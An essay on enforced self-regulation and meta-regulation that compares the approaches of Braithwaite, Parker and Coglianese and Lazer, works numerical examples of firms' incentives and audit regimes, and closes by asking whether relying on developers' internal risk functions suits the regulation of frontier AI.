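# Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation: how regulators can strengthen firms' internal risk functions

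## Regulating a firm's own risk function: the basic ideas

Under enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation, the state requires each firm to run its own system for finding and controlling the risks it creates, and then audits that system. Regulators use versions of these approaches for meat plants, chemical works, mines and railways. Most of the academic literature dates from the 1980s onwards, but Britain's Robens Report argued in 1972 that workplace safety should depend more on firms' own efforts and less on detailed rules.

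The terminology reflects a choice about where to send inspectors. Direct testing is an outside check of the product or workplace itself. For example, a medicines agency can take tablets off the production line and test them. A system audit is an outside check of whether a firm's risk system exists, whether it works and whether people obey it. An agency using this approach can leave most of the testing to the manufacturer, and check whether the manufacturer's laboratory catches weak batches and whether managers act when it does.

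In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) described an American company's drug plant in Australia. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Company headquarters sent its own compliance group unannounced twice a year, normally three people who stayed for over a week. The company's inspections therefore normally took at least 30 person-days a year, compared with one for the government's.

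The company's auditors also had advantages that hiring more government inspectors would not have matched. They tended to be better trained, and they knew the firm's products. One American executive told Braithwaite that company officers were instructed to answer only the questions that inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked and to volunteer nothing, while the firm's compliance staff could ask anyone anything. A quality manager suspected that if his laboratory staff found a sample at 80% strength, they would assume the test was faulty and record 100%. He occasionally tested them by adding understrength product to the samples, which a government inspector had no legal authority to do.

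This evidence comes from interviews, many of them anonymous, and the firms with such compliance groups were among the more reputable in the industry. One plant is also weak evidence about the others. But inspection figures from the securities industry support the same conclusion. The American dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while government inspectors reached 5.5% of non-member dealers in 1969.

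A firm may still not act on what its auditors find. Braithwaite thought companies were more capable than government of policing their own conduct, but not necessarily more willing. Left to itself, a company will stop many violations that lose it money, others that cost nothing to stop, and a few that are profitable in the short run, if stopping them teaches employees to take the rules seriously. For other violations, he expected managers to ignore most of what their compliance staff recommended. The theories below are all attempts to use companies' ability to police themselves without relying on their willingness to do it.

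### Risk staff, and what an outside check does to them

A firm's internal risk function is the staff whose job is to find, measure and challenge its risks. It includes risk management, compliance and internal audit. Many large firms organise this work using the three lines model. The first line is the managers who run the business and handle risks as they arise. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who oversee how those managers handle risk. The third is the internal auditors, who check the work of the first two. In a drug plant, the production manager would be in the first line, the quality staff in the second, and a visiting team of auditors in the third.

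All three lines work for the company whose output they may have to stop, and relations are not always friendly. When Braithwaite asked a production manager in Guatemala whether he saw the quality auditors from headquarters as part of his own team, the manager said he thought of them as "a pain in the ass".

When a regulator starts checking, a firm may respond by doing more of its own risk work (crowding in) or less (crowding out). Executives at two companies openly told Braithwaite about crowding out, in which the government's check had partly replaced the firm's own. A senior Australian at an international drug company said that if the company fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. An American executive said that his colleagues often disagreed about whether a product was safe, and sometimes sent the question to the FDA to avoid deciding it themselves.

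Moving from direct testing to system audits does not remove the danger. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give a small numerical example. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its own processes will turn up a change worth $1 million to it. The study has an expected value of $100,000, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study turns up a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value becomes

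0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

and a firm that has the choice will not do the study. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to act on findings needs some duty to plan beside it, if only to make the firm's planning visible to the regulator. The example assumes a firm that calculates coolly and can decline to look. Both assumptions seem fair for a firm deciding whether to commission an expensive hazard study, and less so for one whose engineers already know about the hazard.

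A firm can also do the study badly on purpose. Paper compliance means having the required documents and procedures without the conduct they describe. Scholars also call it ritualism or cosmetic compliance. It is harder to detect in a system audit than through direct testing, because much of what the auditor sees is documents.

### Four versions of the idea

Braithwaite presented his 1982 proposal as deliberately "impractical". He was criticizing both slow, detailed government rulebooks and the naivety of trusting companies. Under enforced self-regulation, the government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would approve them or send them back, and citizens' groups could comment. The company would then pay for its own independent inspection group, which would do most of the policing. Government inspectors would mainly check that this group was independent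 and tough, especially by looking at how many violators the company had disciplined. If management overruled the group, the group's director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Firms too small to afford such a group would stay under ordinary inspection.

Braithwaite argued that letting companies write law for themselves would make convictions easier, and he used accounting to show why. Most countries required "true and fair" accounts, a phrase so vague that a defendant could always find an eminent expert to call his practices acceptable. A single detailed code for every business, from a backyard workshop to a bank, would fit hardly any of them. Rules written for one company could be both short and specific, and a prosecutor would only have to show that the company had broken them.

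Ten years later Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, fitted the proposal into a general theory. A responsive regulator starts with persuasion and becomes harsher or milder depending on how the firm behaves, using an enforcement pyramid that runs from advice at the base to loss of licence at the top. Enforced self-regulation sits partway up, for use when plain self-regulation has worked poorly and before the state dictates the rules itself. The book criticised the debate between supporters of strong regulation and supporters of deregulation as out of touch with events. American enforcement under the Clean Water Act, for example, had dropped by 1982 to 27% of its 1977 peak, but two years later was 30% above the 1977 level. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to take part, so that a regulator on good terms with an industry would not end up serving it.

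Christine Parker's book *The Open Corporation* (2002) looked from inside the large company at meta-regulation, her term for regulation aimed at how a firm regulates itself. Parker (2021) restates the argument in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*. A company first commits itself to responding to public concerns, then acquires the skills to do so, and then builds the purpose into its routines. At each stage, outsiders can push it forward or let it stall. The state's role is to oversee the company's internal responsibility systems. Environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance staff bring public values into the firm, and employees, unions, customers and campaigners contest its decisions. Parker complains that later writers and regulators have often reduced meta-regulation to one agency managing one firm's risk management, with no democratic participation. Her complaint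 is fair to the book, though the narrower meaning is now common.

Coglianese and Lazer were more interested in choosing between regulatory tools than in democracy. Some rules prescribe a technology and others prescribe a result. They use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that require a firm to analyse its risks, plan and act on them, without prescribing the technical means or the result. Their examples show how broad this definition is. American meat and poultry processors must identify the hazards at every stage of production, choose where to control them, set a limit for each control point and plan what to do when the process exceeds it. The Department of Agriculture does not approve these plans beforehand, but it can find them inadequate later and can take its own samples, so the regime combines audits of the firm's system with direct testing. In Massachusetts, firms that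 use large quantities of toxic chemicals must plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firm has no duty to carry it out. About 80% of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

The four differ most plainly over who writes the rules, whether the state approves them, and what it punishes.

| Version | Who writes the rules | State approval | What the state punishes |
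|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced self-regulation (Braithwaite) | The firm, above a minimum set by the legislature | Always | Any breach of the approved rules, and a compliance director's failure to report an overruling |
| Responsive regulation (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Varies with how far the regulator has escalated; the firm, at the stage of enforced self-regulation | At that stage, yes | Breaches that the firm fails to deal with itself, more harshly if it does not cooperate |
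| Meta-regulation (Parker) | The firm designs its own system, under pressure from the state and the public | Not a defining step | No single offence; loss of licence is the last resort |
| Management-based regulation (Coglianese and Lazer) | The firm writes a plan to criteria set by the state | Optional | Failure to plan, failure to carry out the plan, or both |

If a firm wrote a weak plan, Braithwaite's agency would return it before it took effect, while the Department of Agriculture might discover the weakness only on a later inspection. A firm that writes a good plan but doesn't follow it has broken the law under Braithwaite's model, but not in Massachusetts.

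Scholars use these labels loosely. Coglianese and Lazer say their management-based regulation resembles what others call enforced self-regulation. Gilad, in *It runs in the family* (2010), places these names and several others in one family, "process-oriented regulation", and treats Parker's version as the member most concerned with learning. The labels are therefore a poor guide to what a particular statute does, and a reader has to check its approval and penalty clauses to find out.

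### Voluntary schemes, deregulation and the Australian dispute

Coglianese and Mendelson (2010), in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, treat voluntary self-regulation and meta-regulation as separate alternatives to command and control, the traditional method of government rules backed by threats. The European Union's eco-management scheme, for example, provides guidelines for managing environmental effects that many firms have adopted voluntarily. Coglianese and Lazer expect such schemes to work where both the planning and the resulting changes pay for themselves. Otherwise, they warn, a firm may sign up for the publicity and go on polluting. Deregulation differs from both approaches because the state withdraws a duty it used to impose. Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation give the firm discretion over how to control a risk but still require it to have a system for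 doing so.

The line is clearer on paper than it was in the retail electricity market of Victoria, Australia, which Fiona Simon, a former employee of the state's energy regulator, studied in the 2017 book *Meta-Regulation in Practice*. According to Chandrashekeran's review of the same title, a light-handed regime left much of the power with the retailers after privatisation in the mid-1990s. The retailers failed to organise themselves and then, oddly, asked for prescriptive rules. Consumer advocates demanded more rules and more enforcement, regulators quarrelled over whether the market was competitive, and state governments kept intervening. The parties had no shared idea of what the public interest was, and Simon concluded that meta-regulation had not served it, mainly because the conflict was too great and the industry too complex.

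Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, replied that Simon had not studied meta-regulation, which he defines as a deliberate effort to induce firms to create their own internal regulations. He argued that she had documented abdication, because the regulators in her case were passive, defensive and weak. He added that she had ignored peer-reviewed research showing that meta-regulation can work.

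Simon's account gives him some support. Campbell, in *Meta-regulation in Practice*, another review, quotes her as writing that the Victorian government behaved as though "the absence of government regulation" were all that a market needed. But Campbell thinks this mattered much less in her account than constant meddling by politicians who wanted to be seen doing something, which is hardly abdication. Chandrashekeran adds that compliance was quite high over the two decades and customer protections held up fairly well, which does not look like a collapse of oversight either.

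Even so, Coglianese seems right on the main point. Withdrawing from a market or interfering in it from year to year is not the same as requiring each retailer to run a system for protecting its customers and then checking whether the system works. The disagreement is partly about definition, since Simon's case comes closer to meta-regulation on a wider definition such as Scott's in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn?*, which includes advertising codes, professional bodies and even soft government encouragement of corporate responsibility.

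Coglianese's defence makes the theory impossible to disprove if supporters can relabel every failure as abdication. They can avoid this by setting the test for meta-regulation before they know how a regime turned out. The test is whether firms had a legal duty to run a risk system, and whether somebody with the power to punish them looked at how it worked. Victoria's regime, as the reviewers describe it, does not meet this test. If a regime meets it and still does not prevent the harm, that is evidence against meta-regulation.

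## Deciding whether to rely on the firm's own risk function

Legislators can control a hazard by requiring firms to run a risk system, prescribing the equipment that every firm must use, or setting a result and leaving the method open. Coglianese and Lazer proposed choosing among these approaches based on what a government would have to find out for each and how much that would cost.

If most firms in an industry have similar operations and their technology changes slowly, a regulator can work out one good solution and prescribe it to all of them. If the regulator can cheaply measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it, it can set a limit and let each firm find the cheapest way to stay within it. When firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, neither approach works well. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation then, because firms know far more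 than the government about how their operations could go wrong.

The test works better on one cause of harm at a time than on a whole industry, because a single industry can need all three approaches. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a study of high-hazard industries by the US National Academies, gives examples from oil and gas pipelines. Steel pipes corrode from the outside. Engineers understand the cause, and applying a low-voltage current to the pipe works under a wide range of conditions, so American and Canadian regulators require it. A pipe can also split if the pressure inside is too high. The safe pressure depends on the type of steel, the thickness of the wall and the method of fabrication, so the American regulator supplies a formula for the maximum pressure and leaves the design to the operator. Excavators and ploughs can also hit a pipe, and how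 likely this is depends on what lies around it. The American regulator therefore requires every operator to use a call-before-you-dig system and to write a damage-prevention programme suited to its own route.

Meat processing fails both parts of the test. Inspectors cannot see or smell bacteria on carcasses, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. The plants also differ too much for one prescribed process to suit them all. The risk of chemical accidents is even harder to measure, because no laboratory test exists for safe handling and accidents are rare.

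Firms that look alike can manage the same hazard very differently. Braithwaite cites a presidential commission's figures for two American coal companies. Westmoreland Coal, with 29 underground mines, had 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours, while United States Steel, with 28, had 3. Geology may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Coglianese and Lazer accept that in some uniform industries, requiring firms to manage well may achieve more than any technology the government could prescribe.

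### What the firm and the regulator need

Firms may be unable to manage a hazard through their own risk functions even when the hazard is suited to that approach. When the American pipeline regulator extended its management requirements to local gas distribution, the new rules covered hundreds of small utilities. Many complained that they had too few engineers to design a management system and asked for prescriptive rules, which at least told them what to do. According to the National Academies, large pipeline and offshore companies generally preferred the flexible rules.

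Braithwaite would keep small firms under ordinary inspection, and this exception suits such cases. Small firms also find it hard to check their own work independently, because in a workshop of ten people, whoever checks a batch may well have made it. A sensible threshold would therefore depend on whether a firm can separate its checkers from the people they check, and staff numbers are only a rough guide to that.

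Under management-based regulation, the regulator does not have to design every safeguard itself, but it also needs staff with the unfamiliar skill of recognising a bad design. The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors permanently in meat plants, yet when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. These were fewer than 1% of the department's plants and may not have been typical. But Coglianese and Lazer also report that the resident inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review all the plans in their areas.

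Then there is the firm's motive. Coglianese and Lazer describe it with four quantities. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings it a gain or loss *M*, which it learns only by planning. It expects a penalty *P₁* if it does not plan, and *P₂* if it plans but does not act. A firm that has finished its plan will carry it out if

*M* > −*P₂*,

that is, if acting pays or if the loss is smaller than the penalty for not acting. Before that, it will plan if the payoff it expects from doing so, after subtracting *C*, is better than paying *P₁*. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case neither planning nor acting pays for itself. Food is an example, because investigators often cannot trace an illness to one plant, and so the plant that caused it may never bear the cost.

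A regulator therefore needs to be able to raise *P₁* or *P₂*, by catching more neglect or punishing it harder, but it does not need willing firms. If it can do neither, it should not expect firms to carry out costly plans. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought such strategies deserved more use but warned that their results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for them to be the main means of environmental protection.

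### When an outside check replaces internal effort

The state's own testing, like its penalties, affects a firm's motive to police itself. One drug company executive told Braithwaite that finding faked results was the Health Department's job. That firm had handed over some of its sense of responsibility along with the checking. Braithwaite adds that irresponsible companies were often happy to give an agency incomplete facts and then treat its approval as permission to go ahead.

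This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault has a 10% chance of occurring and would cost the firm 100, and that internal work costing 4 would cut that chance to 4%. The firm does the work because it lowers the expected loss from 10 to 4, a saving of 6, which is more than the work costs.

Now a government laboratory starts testing the product. It catches half of all faults before they do any harm, and a caught fault costs the firm nothing. The share of products that cause harm is now 5% without internal work and 2% with it. The work now saves the firm only 3, which is less than it costs, so the firm stops doing it. The risk to the public rises from 4% before the laboratory opened to 5%.

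Finally, the government adds a system audit, with an expected fine of 2 for a firm that neglects its internal work (for example, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 20). Neglect now costs the firm 7 in total and the work costs it 6, so the firm resumes the internal work and the risk falls to 2%.

| Outside check | Firm's expected cost if it does the work | Firm's expected cost if it does not | What it does | Remaining risk |
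|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 | Works | 4% |
| Direct testing | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 | Stops | 5% |
| Direct testing and a system audit | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Works | 2% |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a fault caught by the test costs the firm nothing. If each caught fault cost 50 in delay and repairs, internal work would save the firm 4.5 and it would never stop doing it. The firm breaks even when a caught fault costs about 33. If failing the test costs more than 100, perhaps because the regulator blocks a profitable launch, internal work is worth more to the firm than it was when nobody tested, so direct testing can increase the firm's own effort.

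The accuracy of the test also matters. The firm stops doing its own work once the laboratory catches more than a third of faults. If the laboratory catches between a third and 60%, the public is worse off than with no laboratory. Above 60%, the test alone brings the risk below 4%, so the loss of internal effort is wasteful but not dangerous.

The example also assumes that the laboratory catches the same share of faults whether or not the firm has done its work. If the laboratory catches only faults that the firm's work would have prevented, that work saves only 1, and a fine of 2 is too small to make the firm resume it. If the laboratory concentrates on faults the firm tends to miss, the firm's work can save as much as 5, and the firm keeps doing it without a fine. A government laboratory therefore does more good, and discourages the firm's own effort less, when it looks for different faults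 from the firm.

Direct testing can crowd out the firm's own work only if the firm would otherwise have done that work. If a fault cost the firm only 50, the work would save it 3, too little for the firm to do it even without direct testing. Direct testing would then halve the risk, from 10% to 5%. The system audit helps only if the auditor can distinguish real work from paperwork. If the firm could satisfy the auditor with documents costing 0.5, it would produce them instead of doing the work, and the risk would stay at 5%.

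The Swiss economist Bruno Frey had a different explanation for why effort may fall. According to his theory of motivation crowding, developed in the 1990s, people do some things because they enjoy them or think them right, and an outside intervention can change that motive as well as adding a reward or a penalty. People care less about the task if they experience the intervention as controlling, and may care more if they experience it as support. In the best-known evidence, Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss community that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste store. About half said they would accept it, but support fell to about a quarter when the interviewers added an offer of compensation.

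In the numerical example nobody's values change, so a modest fine restores the work. If Frey is right, a fine could make things worse unless it is large enough to outweigh the resentment it causes, and effort may not return when the check ends. Braithwaite leaned towards Frey's view. He expected managers to find it harder to disregard rules they had written themselves, and he cited a review of organisational research which found that people accept decisions more readily, and carry them out better, when they have helped make them. He admitted that commitment would be weaker when an agency rejected the firm's first draft.

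Frey's theory fits engineers and compliance staff better than it fits the company itself, which doesn't enjoy its work or feel distrusted. A board deciding whether to pay for a safety team is more like the calculating firm in the table. An inspector who treats a conscientious quality manager as a suspect may well lose that manager's help. But such staff may also welcome an outside check, because it gives them an argument to use against the production side. A survey of villagers cannot show which effect is larger inside a firm. It is also unclear from Braithwaite's interviews whether his executives had stopped caring or had only weighed the costs and benefits.

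### Whether the case holds for AI

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the argument for management-based regulation to AI. Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for fixed rules. A ban on using race as an input, for example, may not prevent discrimination if a model can learn the same pattern from zip codes. They would require companies to identify the risks of their systems, plan how to control those risks, and monitor the systems after release, as the European Union's AI Act already does for high-risk uses.

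*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses the example of a restaurant to explain why measuring results is also difficult. A general-purpose model may take orders well and pass any test of that task. If the restaurant then lets it answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill someone, and the earlier test doesn't measure that risk. Companies may also learn to score well on a test without reducing the real problem. Lawsuits come only after the harm, and a victim may struggle to prove whether the developer, the data supplier or the user caused it.

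They accept fixed rules for narrow uses. For example, AI-assisted brakes can face the same performance test as other brakes, and a rule could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. For everything else, they want companies to do the risk work and outsiders to audit it, since firms may otherwise just "go through the motions". They argue that firms are better placed than regulators to find the problems, "assuming they have the right incentives". Their argument depends heavily on that assumption, but they say much more about why fixed rules fail than about how to create those incentives.

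Their argument covers all of AI, but it is probably strongest for the many businesses that build AI into their own products, because they use it in such varied ways. But plenty of these businesses are small, and may be no better able to run a risk system than the small gas utilities were.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are few enough that a government could put several inspectors in each one and test every major model itself. By contrast, American workplace safety rules on hazardous chemicals cover more than 25,000 sites, and Coglianese and Lazer treat the number of hidden hazards at so many sites as one of the main obstacles to direct inspection. A shortage of inspectors is therefore a poor reason to leave managing risk to frontier developers, although a shortage of people with the right expertise may be a better one.

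Frontier developers also resemble one another more than a juice maker resembles a meat plant, since they all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. This weakens the argument from variety but does not defeat it, because Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology is also stable over time, and AI changes quickly. A rule about how to train a model could be out of date by the time it took effect. The developer also learns about a new model's behaviour before anyone outside does, and this, more than the number of firms, is the reason to use its internal risk function.

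Deciding whether to rely on a firm's risk function is harder when the risk is catastrophic. Coglianese and Crum want companies to plan, act, check the results and revise, and they point to falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness under earlier rules of this kind. Those harms are common and countable, so firms and regulators can learn from their failures. They cannot learn this way from a disaster that happens only once or cannot be undone. The National Academies warn that reducing ordinary injuries on offshore oil platforms may do little about the causes of explosions and capsizings. The *Summary Assessment* from the same study suggests tracking near misses, but says these may not be closely enough related to major accidents to serve as enforceable limits. It also found a lack of systematic research on which kinds of regulation work under which conditions.

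Rare disasters also weaken the firm's motive to reduce risk. In a variation on the earlier example, internal work costing 4 cuts the probability of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.04%. The disaster would cost society 10,000, but the firm is worth only 100 and cannot lose more than that. The work is worth doing because it saves society 0.0006 × 10,000 = 6, but it saves the firm only 0.0006 × 100 = 0.06. No sensible board would pay 4 for that, and the threat of a fine after the disaster would not help, because the firm would already be bankrupt. The penalty has to be for neglect discovered before a disaster, so the system audit is more important for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones.

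The audit is not enough, though, when there is no record of failures to show whether the system it approved worked. Direct tests of a model for dangerous abilities can supply some of the missing evidence, if they measure something closely related to the real danger. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, reviewed research on many kinds of regulation and concluded that no one approach meets every goal and that combinations often do better. For frontier developers, the combination should include a real penalty for failing a test, such as a delayed release. A government that privately reported a developer's faults to it without penalty would recreate the arrangement in the second row of the table.

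## Writing the duty: what the firm must plan and who approves it

A legislature that relies on firms' own risk systems must decide what each firm has to write down, who reads it, and what happens if the firm doesn't follow it. Under Braithwaite's proposal, the firm drafts the rules, outsiders comment, an agency approves or returns the draft within limits set by statute, and a breach is an offence. The most developed working example he found was in American coal mining.

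### Roof-control plans in coal mines

Roof falls were the leading cause of fatal accidents in American mines, and the right way to support a roof depends on the mine. The federal regulations in force in 1981 therefore let each operator write its own roof-control plan and submit it to the Mine Safety and Health Administration. The regulations set standards for several common methods, such as bolting the whole roof. An operator could use one of these methods or invent its own, if it satisfied the agency's district manager that miners would have "no less than the same measure of protection".

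Officials who ran the scheme told Braithwaite that approvals took a lot of time at first, but that most plans for roofs, dust and ventilation now took a couple of person-days each. About 90% of dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in. A novel plan needed a long written explanation and could take up to 30 person-days. Operators could also ask to replace any mandatory safety standard with an equally protective alternative. The agency had granted about 600 of these petitions since 1977, at roughly three person-days each. All the staff times are the officials' own estimates.

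The agency notified miners and their representatives of the plans it had agreed with companies, and protests by local miners sometimes forced it to reverse an approval. These miners were unusually well placed to comment because they knew the roof and would be working under it. Outside comment can slow approval, though. According to figures Braithwaite cites, a construction permit for a nuclear power plant in 1973 took six months on average if only the applicant took part and 29 months if an outside party had full standing.

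Braithwaite suggested several ways Congress could write the statutory minimum for mining. It could forbid the agency to approve rules unless they offered better safety than the existing Act. It could also tell the agency not to accept current American practice as good enough, since in 1974 underground miners died at a rate of 0.75 per thousand in the United States and 0.19 in Britain. Five of the 20 largest coal producers had fewer than six lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours, so a third option was to require rules that the agency expected to achieve a rate that low. This last version is specific, but it requires the agency to predict an injury rate from the text of the rules. The roof-control test was easier to apply because an official could compare a new method with a familiar one.

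Breaking an approved plan could lead to prison. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day sentence for failing to follow the company's approved roof-control plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. As far as Braithwaite knew, no other executive had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had approved. He also describes a case in which Chrysler departed from the specifications in its government certificate for vehicle emissions. Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal limits, but the court upheld the penalties.

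The Chrysler ruling makes a firm's own rules enforceable, but it also gives the firm a reason not to promise more than it must. A company that writes a rule stricter than the minimum can be penalized for conduct that would be legal at a competitor. Without pressure from the agency, most firms would probably write rules close to the minimum, so the minimum matters more than one might expect when firms draft their own rules.

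### Who reads the plan, and when

Prior approval is the most expensive arrangement for the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer describe cheaper ones, and several regimes combine them.

| Arrangement | Example | Work for the regulator | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the plan takes effect | Mine roof-control plans; fish processors in Canada | Reads every plan and every major change, and still inspects later | It approves a weak plan, and the firm can then rely on the approval |
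| Filing without approval | Planning reports on toxic chemicals in Massachusetts | Keeps the reports and reads as many as it chooses | Nobody reads them |
| Review at an inspection | Fish processors in the United States | Reads the plan during a visit it would make anyway | A weak plan may operate for years |
| Review only after an accident | American oil-spill plans | Almost none until something goes wrong | The harm comes first |
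| Certification by an outside professional | Engineers for oil-spill plans; authorised planners in Massachusetts | Authorises and checks the certifiers | The certifier wants to please a paying client |

The mining figures allow a rough estimate of how much staff time approval would take elsewhere. Suppose an agency had to approve a plan from each of the 25,000 or so sites under the American workplace rules on hazardous chemicals, and that nine plans in ten took two person-days each while the tenth, a novel one, took 30. The average would be 4.8 person-days, so reading every plan once would take 120,000 person-days, or a year's work for about 545 people at 220 days each. More than 60% of that time would go on the novel plans. A chemical works is probably harder to assess than a mine roof, so the actual time could be much higher.

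Cost seems to explain why Canada required approval for fish processors' food-safety plans and the United States did not. Coglianese and Lazer describe the American regulator, the FDA, as "resource-starved" and its Canadian counterpart as better endowed. But three years after the American rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. Prior approval might have caught the worst plans before they came into use, though the FDA could visit each processor only once a year and would have struggled to read every plan too.

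Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement is more useful when the regulator can't say in advance what a good plan looks like, because the two sides can work that out before the firm spends money on the wrong thing. Early involvement also helps when the regulator knows more than the firm about planning in general and can act as a free consultant, and it makes it harder for a firm to obscure its data or treat the plan as a paper exercise.

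Under the oil-spill rules of 1981, companies that produced, distributed or stored oil had to write a prevention plan that followed guidelines from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred. Before that, it relied on a professional engineer to certify that the plan followed good engineering practice. A company that departed from its plan could face a civil penalty of $5,000 a day. Braithwaite remarked that the scheme went further than his own proposal, because the state was punishing breaches of private rules it had never approved.

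Reviewing plans only after accidents may be acceptable for small, frequent spills, since each one gives the agency a reason to read another plan. It is a poor choice for rare disasters, because the regulator would first read the plan after the damage was done, when the firm might already be bankrupt.

The engineer's certificate fills some of this gap. Outside certifiers can specialise in one kind of plant and may check it more efficiently than a general inspector. If certification is voluntary, the regulator may also learn where to inspect first by seeing which firms refuse to seek it. But Coglianese and Lazer expect a certifier chosen and paid by the firm to be somewhat more lenient than a government inspector. The regulator then has to find out whether the firm complied and, if it didn't, whether the certifier should have noticed.

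A regulator could require approval only for plans covering the most dangerous or unfamiliar operations, and read a sample of the rest. For AI, Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator might require approval of a firm's plan if its models or training methods had already caused problems.

### How specific the required elements should be

The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals calls for a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of "appropriate" technologies, procedures and training. The state's regulations add little more than a duty to make a reasonable effort in good faith. The EPA's rules on chemical accidents are much more detailed. For each process, a firm must write clear instructions for starting up, normal and temporary operation, emergency shutdown, normal shutdown and restarting afterwards. The instructions must also cover what happens if conditions depart from the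 plan, how to correct them and how to inspect the equipment. Workers must have refresher training at least every three years.

An inspector can quickly see whether instructions for an emergency shutdown exist, and can ask an operator to explain them. Whether a technology is "appropriate" is a matter of opinion, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that an inspector who has grown too close to a firm can interpret such a vague word in the firm's favour. But a duty written in too much detail stops managers from adapting the plan to their own plant, which was the reason for letting them write it.

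The EPA's list suggests that regulators can specify the questions every plan must answer and leave the answers to the firm. The questions should be concrete enough for an inspector to tell when an answer is missing. For a hazard, they would be how it could arise, what the firm does to prevent it, what measurement would show that prevention was failing, and who acts on that measurement and how quickly. The Massachusetts law can be vaguer because it does not oblige a firm to carry out its plan.

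Some firms will also want to know what a good plan looks like. The FDA publishes detailed, non-binding guidance on food-safety plans, but a firm that chooses other control measures must establish scientifically that they are adequate. The roof-control rules worked similarly. Both give small firms a model to copy and put the burden of proof on any firm that departs from it. But inspectors may come to treat the guidance as compulsory.

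### Loopholes, routine approval and local deals

Braithwaite accepted that many companies would sneak provisions past the agency, since their lawyers would spend more time on a draft than any official could. He thought there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that businesses find ways around every kind of rule. He suspected that short rules for one company would be no easier to evade than long rules for everyone, because complexity is the usual reason prosecutions fail. He would punish a company more severely for failing to write a rule than for breaking one.

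He added that business already helped write the government's rules. A former president of the American drug manufacturers' association said the association had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years. He said that at least a third never appeared in final form, and that all of them took up a significant part of its suggestions.

These replies deal with badly worded rules better than with missing ones. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that is expensive to fix and that inspectors are unlikely to notice. These are also the hazards on which the regulator most needs the firm's knowledge. The problem is worse under Braithwaite's scheme, because the state prosecutes companies only for breaking their own rules, and a company that leaves out a hazard has no rule about it to break. A legislature could close this gap by making it an offence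 to omit a hazard that the firm knew about or should have found. To prove the offence, the regulator would need evidence from outside the plan, such as its own measurements or testimony from employees whom the law protects from retaliation.

Approval can also become a formality. Braithwaite expected fairly junior officials to do most of it by following guidelines, and he imagined many companies copying their rules from a trade association or from each other. That keeps costs down, but a company that fills in the agency's questionnaire may not have studied its own hazards. In that case the agency has in effect written the rule, and has lost the main benefit of asking the firm to write it.

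Routine approval is most dangerous when officials treat an unusual plan like an ordinary one. Airlines write many of the operating procedures for each route, including altitudes and flight paths, and the national aviation authority approves them. Braithwaite thought a quick look was enough for a common route such as New York to London, but that a flight from Auckland to Antarctica needed painstaking scrutiny. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane with 257 people aboard crashed in Antarctica, and he attributed the disaster partly to a failure of that scrutiny. The agency's more experienced staff should therefore sort the unusual plans from the ordinary ones, even if junior officials handle the rest.

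A slow agency creates a different problem. Coglianese and Lazer thought the backlog of unreviewed plans at American meat plants might lead plants either to keep outdated plans because the agency had no time to review new ones, or to change their plans and operate for years before anyone checked the changes. The first outcome is more likely if the rule requires prior approval, and the second if it doesn't.

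The objection to local deals is that an agency negotiating with one company at a time will concede things it could never concede publicly to a whole industry. National campaigners may fight a weak pollution standard but are unlikely to contest a single factory's permit. Braithwaite's answer was to set some rules nationally and others locally. The limit on coal dust in the air should be national and non-negotiable, and a mine that could not meet it should close. Roof design could be decided locally, because the miners working under the roof would take more interest in it than any national group.

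He also argued that different standards for different firms could protect the public better than one standard for all. He took this argument from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. When a government tightens a standard, the firms that comply become safer, but some others decide the penalty is now cheaper than complying. Beyond a certain point, tightening makes overall performance worse, and that point differs from firm to firm. An agency could therefore demand more from firms that can improve cheaply.

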